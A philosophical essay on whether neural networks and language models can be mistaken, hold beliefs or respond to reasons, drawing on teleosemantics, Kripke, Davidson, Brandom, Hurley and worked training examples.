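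## Whose error is corrected when a network learns

A model that believes Greg lives in Italy is mistaken if he lives in Spain, but a model that is only keeping track of a story about Greg is not. Anything with beliefs can be wrong in this way, so a network that couldn't be wrong about anything would have no beliefs. Engineers train networks by correcting errors, but a single step of training leaves it unclear whether those errors belong to the network.

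### One step of training

The smallest network that can learn is a single unit with one input, x, and one weight, w. It multiplies them and passes the result through the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which gives a number between 0 and 1. We read this output, p, as the probability that a photograph shows a dog. If x is 1 and w starts at 0, then p = σ(0) = 0.5.

The photograph does show a dog, and someone has given it the label 1. The loss for that label is −ln p, or 0.693. The training program calculates the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. The loss changes with p at the rate −1/p, and p changes with w at the rate p(1 − p)x. The gradient is their product, (p − 1)x, or −0.5, so increasing the weight will lower the loss. The program multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, a number that sets the size of the step, and subtracts the result from the weight.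 With a learning rate of 1, the new weight is 0.5. The same photograph now gives p = 0.622, and the loss has fallen to 0.474.

Now suppose the person labelling the photograph pressed the wrong key and entered 0. The loss for that label is −ln(1 − p), which is again 0.693, and the gradient is px, or 0.5. The weight falls to −0.5 and p to 0.378. The loss falls to 0.474, as before. Someone who saw only the losses couldn't tell which run had the wrong label and so moved the output away from the truth.

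The training program corrects the network's output towards the label, whether or not the label is right. A person who presses the wrong key while labelling a photograph makes a mistake in the ordinary sense, because she meant to record what was in it. In *Loss*, Campolo (2025) contrasts the error measured in training with the error that concerned nineteenth-century astronomers, who wanted to know how far their measurements were from a true value that nobody knew. A training program measures how far an output is from a desired output that somebody has already supplied.

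A wrong label can stand out among many photographs, because a network that has learned from the others will have a high loss on it. Engineers can use this to find labelling mistakes. But the training program only pushes the weights harder towards the wrong label, since the gradient grows with the distance between the output and the label. The unit doesn't correct anything either, because the training program is separate from it and does the work of calculating the gradient and changing the weight.

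### Four things called error

The loss is a distance from a label, but "error" can also mean a failure to perform a function. A heart that stops pumping has failed in this sense, and so has a network that produces gibberish because a damaged disk scrambled its weights. The heart isn't wrong about anything, but a fuel gauge stuck at "full" misrepresents an empty tank as full. Finally, a driver who runs out of petrol can recognise that she was wrong to think there was fuel in the tank.

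One of these can occur without the others. If a labeller marks a picture of a wolf as "dog", a network may learn to output "dog" for that picture with almost no loss, though the animal is a wolf. A working fuel gauge may misrepresent how much fuel is in the tank when the car is on a steep hill. A driver who believes the gauge may never find out that she was wrong if someone fills the tank before she next drives.

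A belief must at least be able to misrepresent. A fuel gauge can misrepresent, but only because its makers and users rely on it to show how much fuel there is. If networks have beliefs of their own, something other than our reading of their outputs should make some of their states wrong.

### Functions that come from training

According to teleosemantics, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, and it gets this function from its history. Ruth Millikan developed one of the best-known versions of this theory. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) illustrates it with frogs. A certain brain activity helped ancestral frogs multiply because it carried information about flies, so the same activity in today's frogs has the function of carrying that information. If a pellet sets it off, the frog's brain misrepresents the pellet as a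 fly. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains that the mechanism producing a state must have the right history of selection, and the rest of the system must use the state in the right way. It isn't enough for the state to vary with the surroundings.

Fred Dretske's version relies on learning within one lifetime. Butlin (2022) explains it in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because of the state's link with red pellets. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets, and is even willing to say that the bird believes they are there.

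Butlin thinks that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets the same conditions. Some pattern of activity in AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects that pattern to the output "panda" because of this correlation. Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in networks. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, but Butlin thinks it has no goals and doesn't conclude that it is an agent.

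It isn't obvious that training can play the role of natural selection, because in the example with one unit no rival weights competed. The program calculated which way to move its only weight. But birds learn without rivals too, and Nicholas Shea therefore counts learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right, alongside natural selection and whatever helps a system to persist. On his account, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) puts it, an outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour. The list of sources has to be selective, because something can exist because of its effects without having those effects as its function. Butlin repeats an old example, a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it.

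But if training creates functions, it can create them from wrong labels. Suppose the labellers always mark huskies as wolves. Training will reinforce the output "wolf" for huskies, and on this account that becomes the right output. We can still call this output wrong because huskies aren't wolves, but then we are judging the network by our standard and not by one it acquired in training.

Training can also leave a function unclear. Suppose every dog in the training photographs is standing on grass. A state that responds to grass would have worked just as well in training as one that responds to dogs. If the network then labels a sheep in a field "dog", has it mistaken the sheep for a dog, or correctly detected grass? This is a form of what *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls Fodor's disjunction problem, which any theory of representation must solve. A photograph of a dog on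 a beach would show which feature the state responds to, but not which it is supposed to respond to. Frogs raise the same difficulty, since their ancestors would have done as well with a detector for small dark moving things as with one for flies.

Davidson's "Swampman" is a more general objection. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact replica of a living man. The replica talks and acts like him, but it has no history of selection or learning, so on these theories none of its states represents anything. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce AlexNet's weights, the network would classify pictures exactly as AlexNet does, but on these theories it couldn't misrepresent one. Butlin accepts that a swampman wouldn't be an agent at first either. *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives a more realistic case, in which a new trait that immediately helps bacteria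 to survive seems to have a function before selection has had time to act on it.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* avoids these problems by basing a system's functions on how people use it now. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, whatever its training rewarded. If a part of the network contributes to that job, its contribution is its function, even if no engineer knows the part exists. Similarly, the minerals that made Roman concrete last in seawater had a function in it, though the Romans didn't know about them. So a part whose function is to carry information about pandas misrepresents when it fails to do so.

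This fits the way engineers look for faults, and it gives the sensible answer about huskies. But it makes the network's errors even more like the fuel gauge's. If one company used a model to answer questions and another used an exact copy to write fiction, the same state could misrepresent something in the first model but not in the copy. That is an odd result if we want to know what the model itself gets wrong.

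### What the network was supposed to compute

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein a reason to doubt that anything inside a system could settle which of its answers are errors. His example is a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a rule that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her earlier sums fit both rules, so they don't explain why 125, rather than 5, is the right answer for her to give.

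Kripke rejects the reply that she was always disposed to say 125, because a disposition is a fact about what she will say, and we wanted to know what she should say. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. If their dispositions set the standard, the answers they get that way would be right too.

A network's weights completely determine its dispositions, so if they also set the standard of correctness, no output could be an error. Suppose we train a network on sums of numbers below 57, and it then outputs 5 for 68 + 57. We would say that it had failed to add, but its behaviour perfectly fits Kripke's function quus, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke thought that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended. Bikić and Mukherjee (2024), in *Pragmatist Intelligence*, similarly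 argue that we cannot tell whether a network's outputs are right or wrong by measuring its hardware, because the standard comes from outside. They also warn against assuming that a system follows a rule because its behaviour fits one. For example, a visitor who is silent in a cemetery may be showing respect or may have a sore throat.

An example from Verhaegh (2009), in *Pre-Determinant Cognition in Neural Networks*, shows that whether a network's output is correct can depend on the user. A small network has two inputs and one output, and outputs 1 unless both inputs are 0. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", the network computes "or". For the inputs 0 and 1 it correctly outputs 1, because "false or true" is true. But a user could instead let 1 stand for "false" and 0 for "true". The same network then computes "and", and the same output is correct because "true and false" is false.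 If she wanted "or", the output would be wrong, because "true or false" is true.

Kripke's argument applies to brains as much as to weights, so it can't show that people make real mistakes and networks don't. He takes his solution from Wittgenstein: we count someone as adding if her answers generally agree with the community's. But a whole community can agree on a wrong answer, and a network's answers could match the community's as well as a person's could. Millikan's reply to Kripke is more promising. She argues that a history of selection can determine which rule a creature is supposed to follow, even when its behaviour departs from that rule. For example, an injured fly is still supposed to fly in the way that helped its ancestors survive.

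For our network, this would require showing that addition, not quus, explains its success in training. If we found that it adds each column and carries the extra digit, but that large numbers disrupt the carrying, we could reasonably call the answer 5 a failed addition. We would have little reason to call it that if we instead found a table of stored sums, with 5 as the answer to everything else.

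### Errors that a system can detect

Mark Bickhard, a psychologist and philosopher, has a different objection to functions that depend on history. A frog can't inspect its ancestors, so if its error consists in failing to do what they did, it can never discover the error. Yet animals do discover their errors and learn from them. Bickhard therefore requires that a system be able to detect its own errors, at least sometimes. He thinks representing something is basically anticipating how an interaction with it will go, so an animal can find out it was wrong when the interaction goes differently.

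The single unit fails this requirement, since its label comes from outside and another program makes the comparison. A system trained by reinforcement learning, in which the feedback is a score and not a correct answer, comes closer. Butlin describes one called DQN, which learned to play Atari video games. For each action a in each state of the game s, it estimates Q(s, a), the total score it can expect to follow. After acting, it calculates

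R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the score it has just gained, γ is a number that discounts future scores, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state. Suppose it had estimated 5, gains no points, and arrives in a state where its best estimate is 10. If γ is 0.9, the difference is 0 + 9 − 5 = 4, and DQN raises its earlier estimate. Nobody has told it the right value. It has compared its earlier expectation with a later one. It may still be wrong, of course, because the later estimate might be the bad one.

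Predictive processing, a theory of the brain, makes this sort of comparison central to the mind. Pain and Mann explain that, on this theory, the brain uses models of the world to predict its next sensory input, and updates the models when the input differs from the prediction, a difference called the prediction error. *Predictive coding and representationalism* (2016) argues that such models really represent the world, partly because they allow the system to detect errors in its representations.

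Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, measure a system's misrepresentation against its own generative model, without comparing the system with the facts. A generative model describes how hidden causes, such as animals, produce what the senses receive. Combining it with the evidence gives a probability for each cause. A system usually can't calculate these probabilities exactly, so it approximates them quickly. The degree of misrepresentation is how far the approximation diverges from the probabilities the full model implies.

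Suppose an animal appears in fog. The full model implies a probability of 0.8 that it is a dog and 0.2 that it is a wolf, but the quick approximation gives 0.5 to each. By a standard measure, the divergence between them is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If the approximation moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to zero. But if the animal is a wolf, the system is now further from the truth than it was at 0.5. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore discuss a separate, objective measure of whether a representation matches the facts. Even that measure depends on knowing what the system's states are about, and *Moderate Predictive Processing* argues that the theory has too few constraints to determine this.

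Bickhard's requirement is a good account of what learning from a mistake involves, but it is less convincing as a condition on every mistaken state. A historian may die with a false belief about a battle that left no evidence. Bickhard can account for this case because she could detect many of her other errors, but he then has to accept that a particular state can misrepresent even if its owner could never find out.

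### A robot that drops a belief

*A neural dynamic network drives an intentional agent that autonomously learns beliefs* (Tekülve and Schöner, 2020) describes a simulated robot that finds its own errors. The robot moves along a line among buckets of paint and coloured canvases, and can pick up paint and apply it. The researchers give it a desire by setting a colour for it to try to see on a canvas. The colour-mixing rules in this world are arbitrary, so the robot has to learn them by painting.

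Each of the robot's beliefs is a unit connected to three colours: the paint, the canvas before painting, and the result. One experience is enough to form the connections. When the robot desires yellow, the beliefs with yellow as the result become more active and compete until one wins. The winning belief determines which paint and canvas the robot looks for.

In one run, after the robot had learned a combination that produced blue, the researchers changed the world so that the same combination produced cyan. While the robot painted, the part of the network that holds the expected result was active at blue. When the canvas turned cyan, activity at cyan replaced the activity at blue. A detector responded to the change and briefly inhibited all the belief units, which switched off the belief that had guided the action. An unused unit then became active and learned the new combination.

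No one supplied a label here, and the detector was part of the robot. The standard of correctness was the robot's own prediction, which it compared with what its camera showed. The robot therefore satisfies Bickhard's requirement, at least in a simple form. A teleosemantic theory can also count the old belief as false if the function of these units is to guide painting by matching how colours mix.

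But switching a belief off isn't the same as judging it false. The robot keeps the old belief, with its connections unchanged. It now has one unit for the combination producing blue and another for the same combination producing cyan, and nothing marks the two as incompatible. The next time the robot has a desire for blue, the old belief could become active again. Tekülve and Schöner suggest that a later version could give rejected beliefs less weight.

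In another run, the robot had an active belief about applying purple paint to a purple canvas, but was painting a blue one. When it registered the blue canvas, that belief switched off too, though by a different process. The belief was irrelevant to that canvas, not false. The robot also couldn't consider whether its camera was at fault. If a coloured lamp made a blue canvas look cyan, it would drop a true belief and learn a false one, whereas a person might think to check the lamp.

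### The concept of being wrong

Davidson would deny that the robot has beliefs at all, because he argues in *Rational Animals* that having a belief requires having the concept of belief. One of his examples is surprise. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and then find the pocket empty, you will be surprised. He means more than being startled. You realise that your belief was false, so you must grasp the difference between what you believed and what is the case. In her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Marcia Cavell writes that he thought a creature needs the concept of "making a mistake by the creature's own lights" before it can have any other concepts.

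Davidson thought that we can acquire this concept only by communicating with others. Murphy's teaching guide *Donald Davidson* explains the idea with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey is responding to both the lion and its companion, so it has an example of a response that doesn't fit. A monkey living alone might fail to climb a tree and suffer for it, but on Davidson's view it could never think that it had made a mistake. Tekülve and Schöner's robot is like the lone monkey. It has a unit that responds to a mismatch, but the robot cannot represent that one of its beliefs was false.

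This seems to rule out too much. Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat and barks at one tree when the cat has gone up another. It is natural to say that the dog wrongly thinks the cat is in that tree. Davidson replies that we can't say what exactly the dog thinks. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, illustrates the problem with a dog that wags its tail because its owner is home. If the owner is the President of the United States, it is unclear whether the dog believes that the President is home. Many different sets of beliefs would explain its behaviour equally well, and we have no way to choose between them. Couto takes Davidson's arguments to show only that we could never confirm that such animals think, not that they don't. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, thinks the arguments fail because, on their most plausible readings, experiments can show that at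 least one premise is false.

Young children are a harder case for Davidson, because they can talk. In a 1983 experiment, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy who leaves his chocolate in one cupboard. While he is out, his mother moves it to another. Most three-year-olds say that the boy will look where the chocolate is now, which suggests that they don't yet understand that someone can have a false belief. Some studies of where babies look suggest an earlier understanding, though attempts to repeat them have had mixed results. Yet we readily say that a three-year-old believes her own chocolate is in the cupboard, and that she is wrong if it isn't.

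Davidson could ask what makes this a belief and not just a disposition to go to the cupboard. But there are answers that don't involve the concept of error. The same information may lead the child to fetch a chair, tell her brother where to look and cry if someone locks the cupboard door. It can also combine with other things she believes. These are the signs of belief that Bennett and Stich looked for, and they don't require her to think about her beliefs. Davidson has described what it takes to recognise a mistake as one's own, which is more than it takes to make one. (Language models often write that they were wrong, but whether this is such a recognition depends on whether what they write is reasoning.)

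### Predicting text and getting things right

When a language model learns to predict text, the standard of correctness is whatever somebody wrote next, which may or may not be true.

The Monty Hall problem shows the difference. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers her the chance to switch. If she switches, her chance of winning is two thirds, but many people insist that it is one half. Suppose a model reads ten texts that are identical up to this point, and that three continue with the right answer and seven with the wrong one. Let p now be the probability that our single unit gives to the right answer. The average gradient is p − 0.3, so training stops changing the weight when p reaches 0.3, where the average loss is about 0.61. If the unit gave the right answer a probability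 of 0.99, its average loss would be much higher, about 3.2.

A language model may represent more than what people write. A frog's fly detector exists because it helped frogs to reproduce, but it represents flies, not offspring. Similarly, training might reinforce a state that tracks the facts because tracking them helps to predict words. Real texts differ before the answer appears. A probability textbook will probably give two thirds, while an angry comment on a website may give one half. A model that could work out the right answer and identify the kind of text would predict both texts better than one that relied only on which answer was more common.

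Training on text can therefore reward keeping track of the truth, but it doesn't reward always stating it. A model that continues the angry comment with "one half" has done what its training reinforced and may still represent the odds correctly, so a false sentence from such a model is weak evidence of a false belief.

In later training, the standard comes from scores given to the model's answers. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to give replies that people judged good. That standard is closer to truth when the judges know the subject, but a judge who thought the answer to the Monty Hall problem was one half would reward the wrong reply. Developers also use problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums, code and puzzles with a known answer.

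A checker changes what the training reinforces. Suppose our unit starts with p = 0.3, the value it learned from the texts, which corresponds to a weight of about −0.85. It draws an answer at random according to its probabilities. If it draws two thirds, the checker gives it a score of 1, and a simple learning rule raises the weight by 1 − p, or 0.7, which raises the probability of the right answer to about 0.46. If it draws one half, the score is 0 and the weight stays the same. The probability of the right answer can therefore only rise, however many people have written the wrong one.

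This gives a better reason to say that the model's answers are supposed to be true, and that it fails when they aren't. It is strongest for the kinds of problem the checker covers. Skill in probability might carry over to a question about medical tests, but a checker for puzzles gives little reason to say that the model's opinions about history are supposed to be true. The checker can also be wrong. If someone entered one half in the answer key, the same rule would train the model to say one half, just as the wrong label trained the unit to reject a photograph of a dog. A model that had already learned how the game works might then represent the odds correctly and still give the answer in the key.

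## Reliable response and response to reasons

Training a model on answers that a program can check may make it reliable, but something can be reliable without knowing anything. The philosopher Robert Brandom imagines a parrot whose owner has trained it to say "That's red" when it sees something red, and which hardly ever makes a mistake. A person who said the same words about the same things would know that they were red, but few people would say that the parrot knows this. We need to know what the parrot lacks before we can say whether a trained network lacks it too.

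### The parrot and the thermometer

A thermometer is simpler than the parrot and at least as reliable, but few people would say it knows how warm the room is. Wilfrid Sellars, whose work Brandom develops, gave an account of the difference between reliable response and knowledge in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He thought that when we say someone knows something, we both describe her and place her in the space of reasons, the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says".

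The phrase refers to the ways one claim can support another or rule it out. A woman who says that a ball is red can do several things that the parrot can't. She can tell us that the ball is coloured and that it isn't green. If we ask how she knows, she can say that she is looking at it in daylight. If she learns that a red lamp is shining on it, she will take back what she said, or at least look at the ball somewhere else.

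In *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, Brandom (2025) explains a sentence's content by its role as a premise and as a conclusion. On this view, the parrot has made no claim that it could defend, because for the parrot nothing follows from "That's red" and nothing counts against it. The parrot therefore doesn't believe that the thing is red, and so can't know it either.

Brandom doesn't require people to have grounds for everything they know. A standard example is people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex, often without being able to say how. A sorter may still know that a chick is male, because she understands what it means to call it male (for instance, that it will never lay eggs). The parrot has a similar skill but lacks this understanding.

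### Settling for reliability

Reliabilists think a believer can know something without being able to defend it. According to Alvin Goldman, the best-known of them, knowing something requires that it is true, that one believes it and that a reliable process produced the belief. Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman explain that a process's reliability is the share of the beliefs it produces that are true, so a process that produces 80 true beliefs out of 100 is 80% reliable. David Armstrong compared the way our surroundings produce a belief in us to the way the temperature produces a reading on a thermometer. Reliabilism fits the case of small children and dogs, who seem to know that someone is at the door but can't give reasons.

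But reliabilists usually still require belief for knowledge, even though they don't require reasons. A thermometer is accurate but has no beliefs, so on this view it doesn't know the temperature. The same goes for a classifier that sorts photographs correctly, unless we have some other argument that its outputs express beliefs.

Paul Churchland proposed a reliabilism that does without belief and truth. He thought that much of what people and animals know is skill, and that we should judge networks by what he called representational success. Each photograph that a classifier receives produces a pattern of activity in its hidden units, which we can treat as a point in a space. After training, the points for photographs that the network treats as similar lie close together. Churchland compared this space to a road map, which is a good guide because distances on it match distances on the ground.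 A network represents the world successfully if the distances between its points match real similarities between things. A single point can't do this by itself because success depends on its distances from other points.

Churchland's proposal also answers part of the argument that Ramsey, Stich and Garon based on their Networks A and B. They could find nothing at the level of units and weights that all networks storing the same information have in common. He could say that two networks with quite different weights hold the same theory if the distances between their points are the same.

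Guarini and colleagues tested the proposal in 2011 on networks trained to classify faces as male or female. Each network had 5,824 input units, one for every pixel, and 60 hidden units. The researchers split 89 usable photographs into sets of 44 and 45, trained one network on each set, and tested it on the other. Both networks were right about 89% of the time on faces they hadn't seen, but their hidden units grouped the faces in noticeably different ways. So did those of two networks trained on all 89 photographs until they made no mistakes. On Churchland's definition, these equally reliable networks held different theories.

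There is also more than one way to measure the distance between activations. Suppose a hidden layer has two units, and three faces produce the activations (0, 0), (0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.5). In a straight line, the first face is about 0.42 from the second and 0.5 from the third, so it is more like the second. If we instead add the distances along each axis, it is 0.6 from the second and 0.5 from the third, so it is more like the third. We know the second measure is the one that matters to a driver in a city of square blocks, but we may have no reason to prefer either measure for faces. We can still count how many faces the network gets right without choosing between them.

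Guarini and colleagues conclude that reliability is a matter of performance, which we can recognise without knowing anything about the map. Similarly, if a two-year-old can tell boys from girls by their faces, we say she knows how to do it and don't ask how her brain arranges the faces. Their objection to Churchland's definition seems right, but representational success might still help explain why a network is reliable and predict which new faces it will get wrong.

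### Knowing how and knowing why

A classifier that works on new faces does more than a thermometer, but its ability looks like a skill. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) develops this idea from Gilbert Ryle's work on knowing how. One of Ryle's examples is a witty man who knows how to make good jokes but can't give a recipe for them. It would be odd to ask for his grounds, since people show a skill by using it. The paper contrasts this with knowledge that has a rationale, such as an astronomer's knowledge of sunrise and sunset.

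The example of the astronomer comes from Leibniz. The Greeks and Romans had always seen day turn to night within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to think this happens everywhere, because it doesn't in summer on Nova Zembla, in the Arctic. No number of observations in Rome would have corrected the mistake. The astronomer, who knows how the Earth turns, can explain the pattern and say where it won't hold.

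*Deep Learning and Knowledge* concludes that deep networks produce knowledge-how, but that their opacity generally prevents them from producing knowledge with a rationale. This is reasonable as a claim about what we learn from a network. If nobody can tell why a network classifies a patch of skin as cancerous, a doctor who relies on it has no rationale for her diagnosis. But opacity doesn't show what the network itself has learned. A printed table of sunset times in Rome is completely transparent, yet it contains no rationale. To find out whether a network has learned more than such a table contains, we would have to test it on Nova Zembla without having trained it on Arctic data.

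### One photograph and three claims about reasons

When people say that a network had a reason for its output, they may mean that there is a good reason for that output, that the reason explains why the network produced it, or that the network responded to the reason as a reason. A classifier that labels a photograph of a wolf standing in snow as "wolf" can illustrate how different these claims are.

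The animal in the photograph has the long legs and narrow chest of a wolf, which is a good reason to label it "wolf". That reason depends on the photograph and on what wolves look like, so it would still hold if the classifier were broken and answered "wolf" to everything.

Whether the animal's shape explains the output depends on the network. Suppose that the last unit adds 2 if there is snow, adds 0.5 if the animal has a wolf's shape, subtracts 1, and puts the result through the same squashing function as the unit that learned to recognise dogs. For this photograph the sum is 1.5 and the output is 0.82. If we paint out the snow, the sum falls to −0.5 and the output to 0.38. If we put back the snow and give the animal a dog's shape, the output is still 0.73. The output therefore depends mostly on the snow, and the network will call a husky in snow a wolf. We can say that snow was the reason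 it answered "wolf", in the sense that ice might be the reason a bridge collapsed, but snow is a poor reason for calling an animal a wolf.

In another network, shape might add 2 and snow only 0.5. It would give the same output of 0.82 for the original photograph, but it would get the right answer mainly because of the shape, which actually supports that answer.

Even so, the network doesn't respond to the shape as a reason. Suppose someone has stretched the photograph, so that any dog in it would have long legs. A zoologist who heard about this would stop relying on the legs and look for other evidence. The network has no input for this information, so it would still answer "wolf". Its output depends on the shape, but not on whether the shape is good evidence. Engineers could add an input that signals stretched photographs and train the network to allow for the stretching. But the photograph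 could also show a dog in costume or a sculpture, and the zoologist can deal with such possibilities without special training for each one.

In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley similarly distinguishes acting for a reason from acting merely in the presence of one or in agreement with it. She adds that the reason must cause the action in the right way. A well-known example of the wrong way is Davidson's climber, who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. He realises he could let go, and the thought upsets him so much that his hands loosen and the man falls. His reason for letting go caused his hands to loosen, but he didn't let go for that reason.

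### Reasons and mechanisms

Some philosophers would object to looking for reasons in a network's calculations at all. Ryle called it a category mistake to treat something as if it belonged to a kind it doesn't belong to, as when a visitor sees the colleges and libraries at Oxford, then asks where the university is. John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), contrasts the space of reasons with the realm of law. We place something in the realm of law by showing that it is the sort of thing that generally happens in such conditions. We explain someone's belief by her reasons when we show why, from her point of view, it was the right thing to think. Hornsby's strict line between persons and their parts leads to the same objection. If she and McDowell are right, it is a mistake to say that a hidden layer of any size concluded from the legs that the animal was a wolf.

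They are surely right that the layer doesn't have reasons. When the shape adds 2 to the sum, the number 2 doesn't justify anything. But people who say that a chess computer moved its queen because a bishop was attacking it are talking about the whole computer, not one of its circuits. Showing that none of a system's parts has reasons doesn't rule out that the whole running system has them.

Hurley defends this reply for animals and people. She thinks the structure of someone's reasons need not match the structure of the mechanism, and that it would not threaten rationality even if the brain turned out to be a "reliable but interpretatively inscrutable bowl of spaghetti". She would therefore reject the argument that a network has no beliefs because of how it stores information. But the reply leaves open which whole systems have reasons. The wolf classifier, for example, is a whole system that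 still can't allow for a stretched photograph.

### Animals with reasons of their own

Hurley argues that an animal can act for reasons of its own without having general concepts. Having such concepts, in her sense, means being able to take a piece of information apart, recombine it with others and draw inferences in any context. She requires only that the animal's actions depend on combinations of its perceptions and goals, so that it can try different means to the same end, and that it be able to make mistakes.

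Experiments on rats illustrate the first condition and show that flexibility can be partial, even in one animal. Rats learn to go to the place where food arrives, and they keep going there even if doing so makes the experimenter withhold the food. They also learn to press a lever for food, but they press it less once pressing no longer works. So lever pressing, unlike approaching, depends on information about means and ends. Yet when researchers make sugar unpleasant by pairing it with nausea, the rats immediately become less eager to approach it but keep pressing the lever until they have tasted the sugar again.

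A reason may also be available to an animal in one setting but not in another. The psychologist Sarah Boysen offered a chimpanzee, Sheba, two dishes of sweets. The dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the remaining one. She kept pointing to the dish with more sweets, and so got the one with fewer. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to use. Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number, but she went back to choosing the larger amount when the sweets returned.

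Hurley doubts that Sheba understood the rule all along and just couldn't stop herself from pointing at the sweets. She cites a later experiment in which some pairs had sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other. If sweets are hard to resist, they should be even harder to resist when the alternative is only a numeral. But three of the five chimpanzees did as well with these pairs as with two numerals. Hurley suggests that the symbols gave them a reason they couldn't otherwise use. She doesn't claim to have settled the matter, and her argument requires only that reasons could be bound to a context in this way. For example, a monkey might work out that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C, but be unable to reason in the same way about which tree has the most fruit.

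People can be like this too. In Peter Wason's test, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To check the rule, people must turn over the D and the 7, but 90% to 95% get this wrong. They do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and the task is to find cheats. We don't conclude that the people who fail have no general concepts, because their conversation shows that they do.

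The second condition, that the animal can make mistakes, rules out the thermostat. A thermostat can cope with different conditions, but nothing about its dispositions determines whether it is wrong about how to reach one temperature or right about how to reach another. Hurley thinks an animal can be wrong in this sense because it controls its behavior in a much more complicated way and because evolution has given it functions. She admits that she can't prove this, and points out that Kripke's puzzle about rules is no easier to solve for people with concepts.

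Hurley's conditions distinguish among networks. The wolf classifier has no ends, and so nothing to combine with what it detects. DQN, the network that learned to play Atari games, can use many different moves to get points. But if researchers made the points harmful, it would go on pursuing them until new experience had changed its estimates, much as the rats went on pressing the lever. An agent built on a language model, by contrast, can use the same information for a new end. If it has located a file that the user wants to read, and she decides to delete the file instead, it can use the location to delete it. Training may also give the agent functions that it can fail to perform.

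Hurley's idea of context-bound reasons also fits some of the unevenness of language models. The model that used a false law of gravity in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text may have had information it could use only in one kind of task. On Hurley's view, it would still have to use that information flexibly within the task to count as having a reason there. Her argument concerns reasons for action, and she allows, for the sake of argument, that reasons for belief might require concepts. If they do, a network could have reasons for what it does but none for what it believes.

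### The dispute about language models

Unlike Brandom's parrot, a chatbot can tell us, when asked, what follows from "That's red" and what would show that it was false. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, restates an argument from a 2025 article that language models are nevertheless outside the space of reasons, because they conform to the rules of inference without following them. On this argument, children learn to speak among people who correct them and treat them as answerable for what they say, whereas a model learns which words tend to go together, so the only norms it responds to are statistical.

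Sambrotta relies on two points that Brandom takes from Wittgenstein. First, following a rule takes more than behaving regularly, as Kripke's puzzle also illustrates. Second, following a rule can't always involve consulting a statement of it. We can misapply a statement, so we would need another rule for applying it, and so on forever. At some point people must simply respond correctly. So if a network consults no rules, that doesn't show that it isn't following any.

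The claim about training is weaker. Sambrotta knows that developers train models further with human feedback but thinks the norms remain statistical. This doesn't fit training with a checker, which rewards the right answer however many people have written the wrong one. Such training might still produce only reliable responses, like those of a trained parrot. But there is evidence that some models can also use what follows from a claim. The model that learned a false temperature for baking cakes, for example, used that temperature in tasks that didn't mention it. Sambrotta rejects the view that chatbots are like small children beginning to make assertions, arguing that chatbots lack even partial sensitivity to the norms of inference. Results like the one about cakes make this argument hard to defend.

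Models can also respond to the wrong things. In Aggarwal's experiment, a fabricated market display made them bolder. That is closer to responding to what usually accompanies reasons than to the reasons themselves.

Sambrotta's final argument is that no behaviour can settle whether a chatbot responds to reasons. Chatbots appear to offer reasons, reply to challenges and retract claims, but Sambrotta thinks they only simulate doing so because they can't take on commitments. *The Testimony Gap* similarly argues from Brandom's work that only a moral agent can give reasons. Whether simulating something amounts to doing it depends on what is simulated. An actor who says "I do" on stage doesn't get married, but a computer that simulates adding two numbers does add them. Working out what follows from a claim seems to be like adding, while taking responsibility for the claim may be more like getting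 married. A model could therefore work out what follows from a claim without taking responsibility for it, though Brandom thinks the two can't be separated. Sambrotta also cites Simonelli, who uses Brandom's theory of meaning to suggest that a system might have conceptual understanding without any of the awareness that animals have.

Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's theory to reach the opposite conclusion in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*. On this account, an AI system belongs in the space of reasons if it can offer reasons and ask others for theirs, however complex its network is. This sensible condition separates systems that people often lump together, such as a chatbot that can defend or withdraw a recommendation and an online shop's program that recommends books but can't discuss its recommendations. But Sambrotta and Marchettoni could watch the same conversation and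 still disagree about whether the chatbot was giving reasons. The condition needs to be more exact. It could require, for example, that a system can cope with a new objection as the zoologist copes with a stretched photograph.

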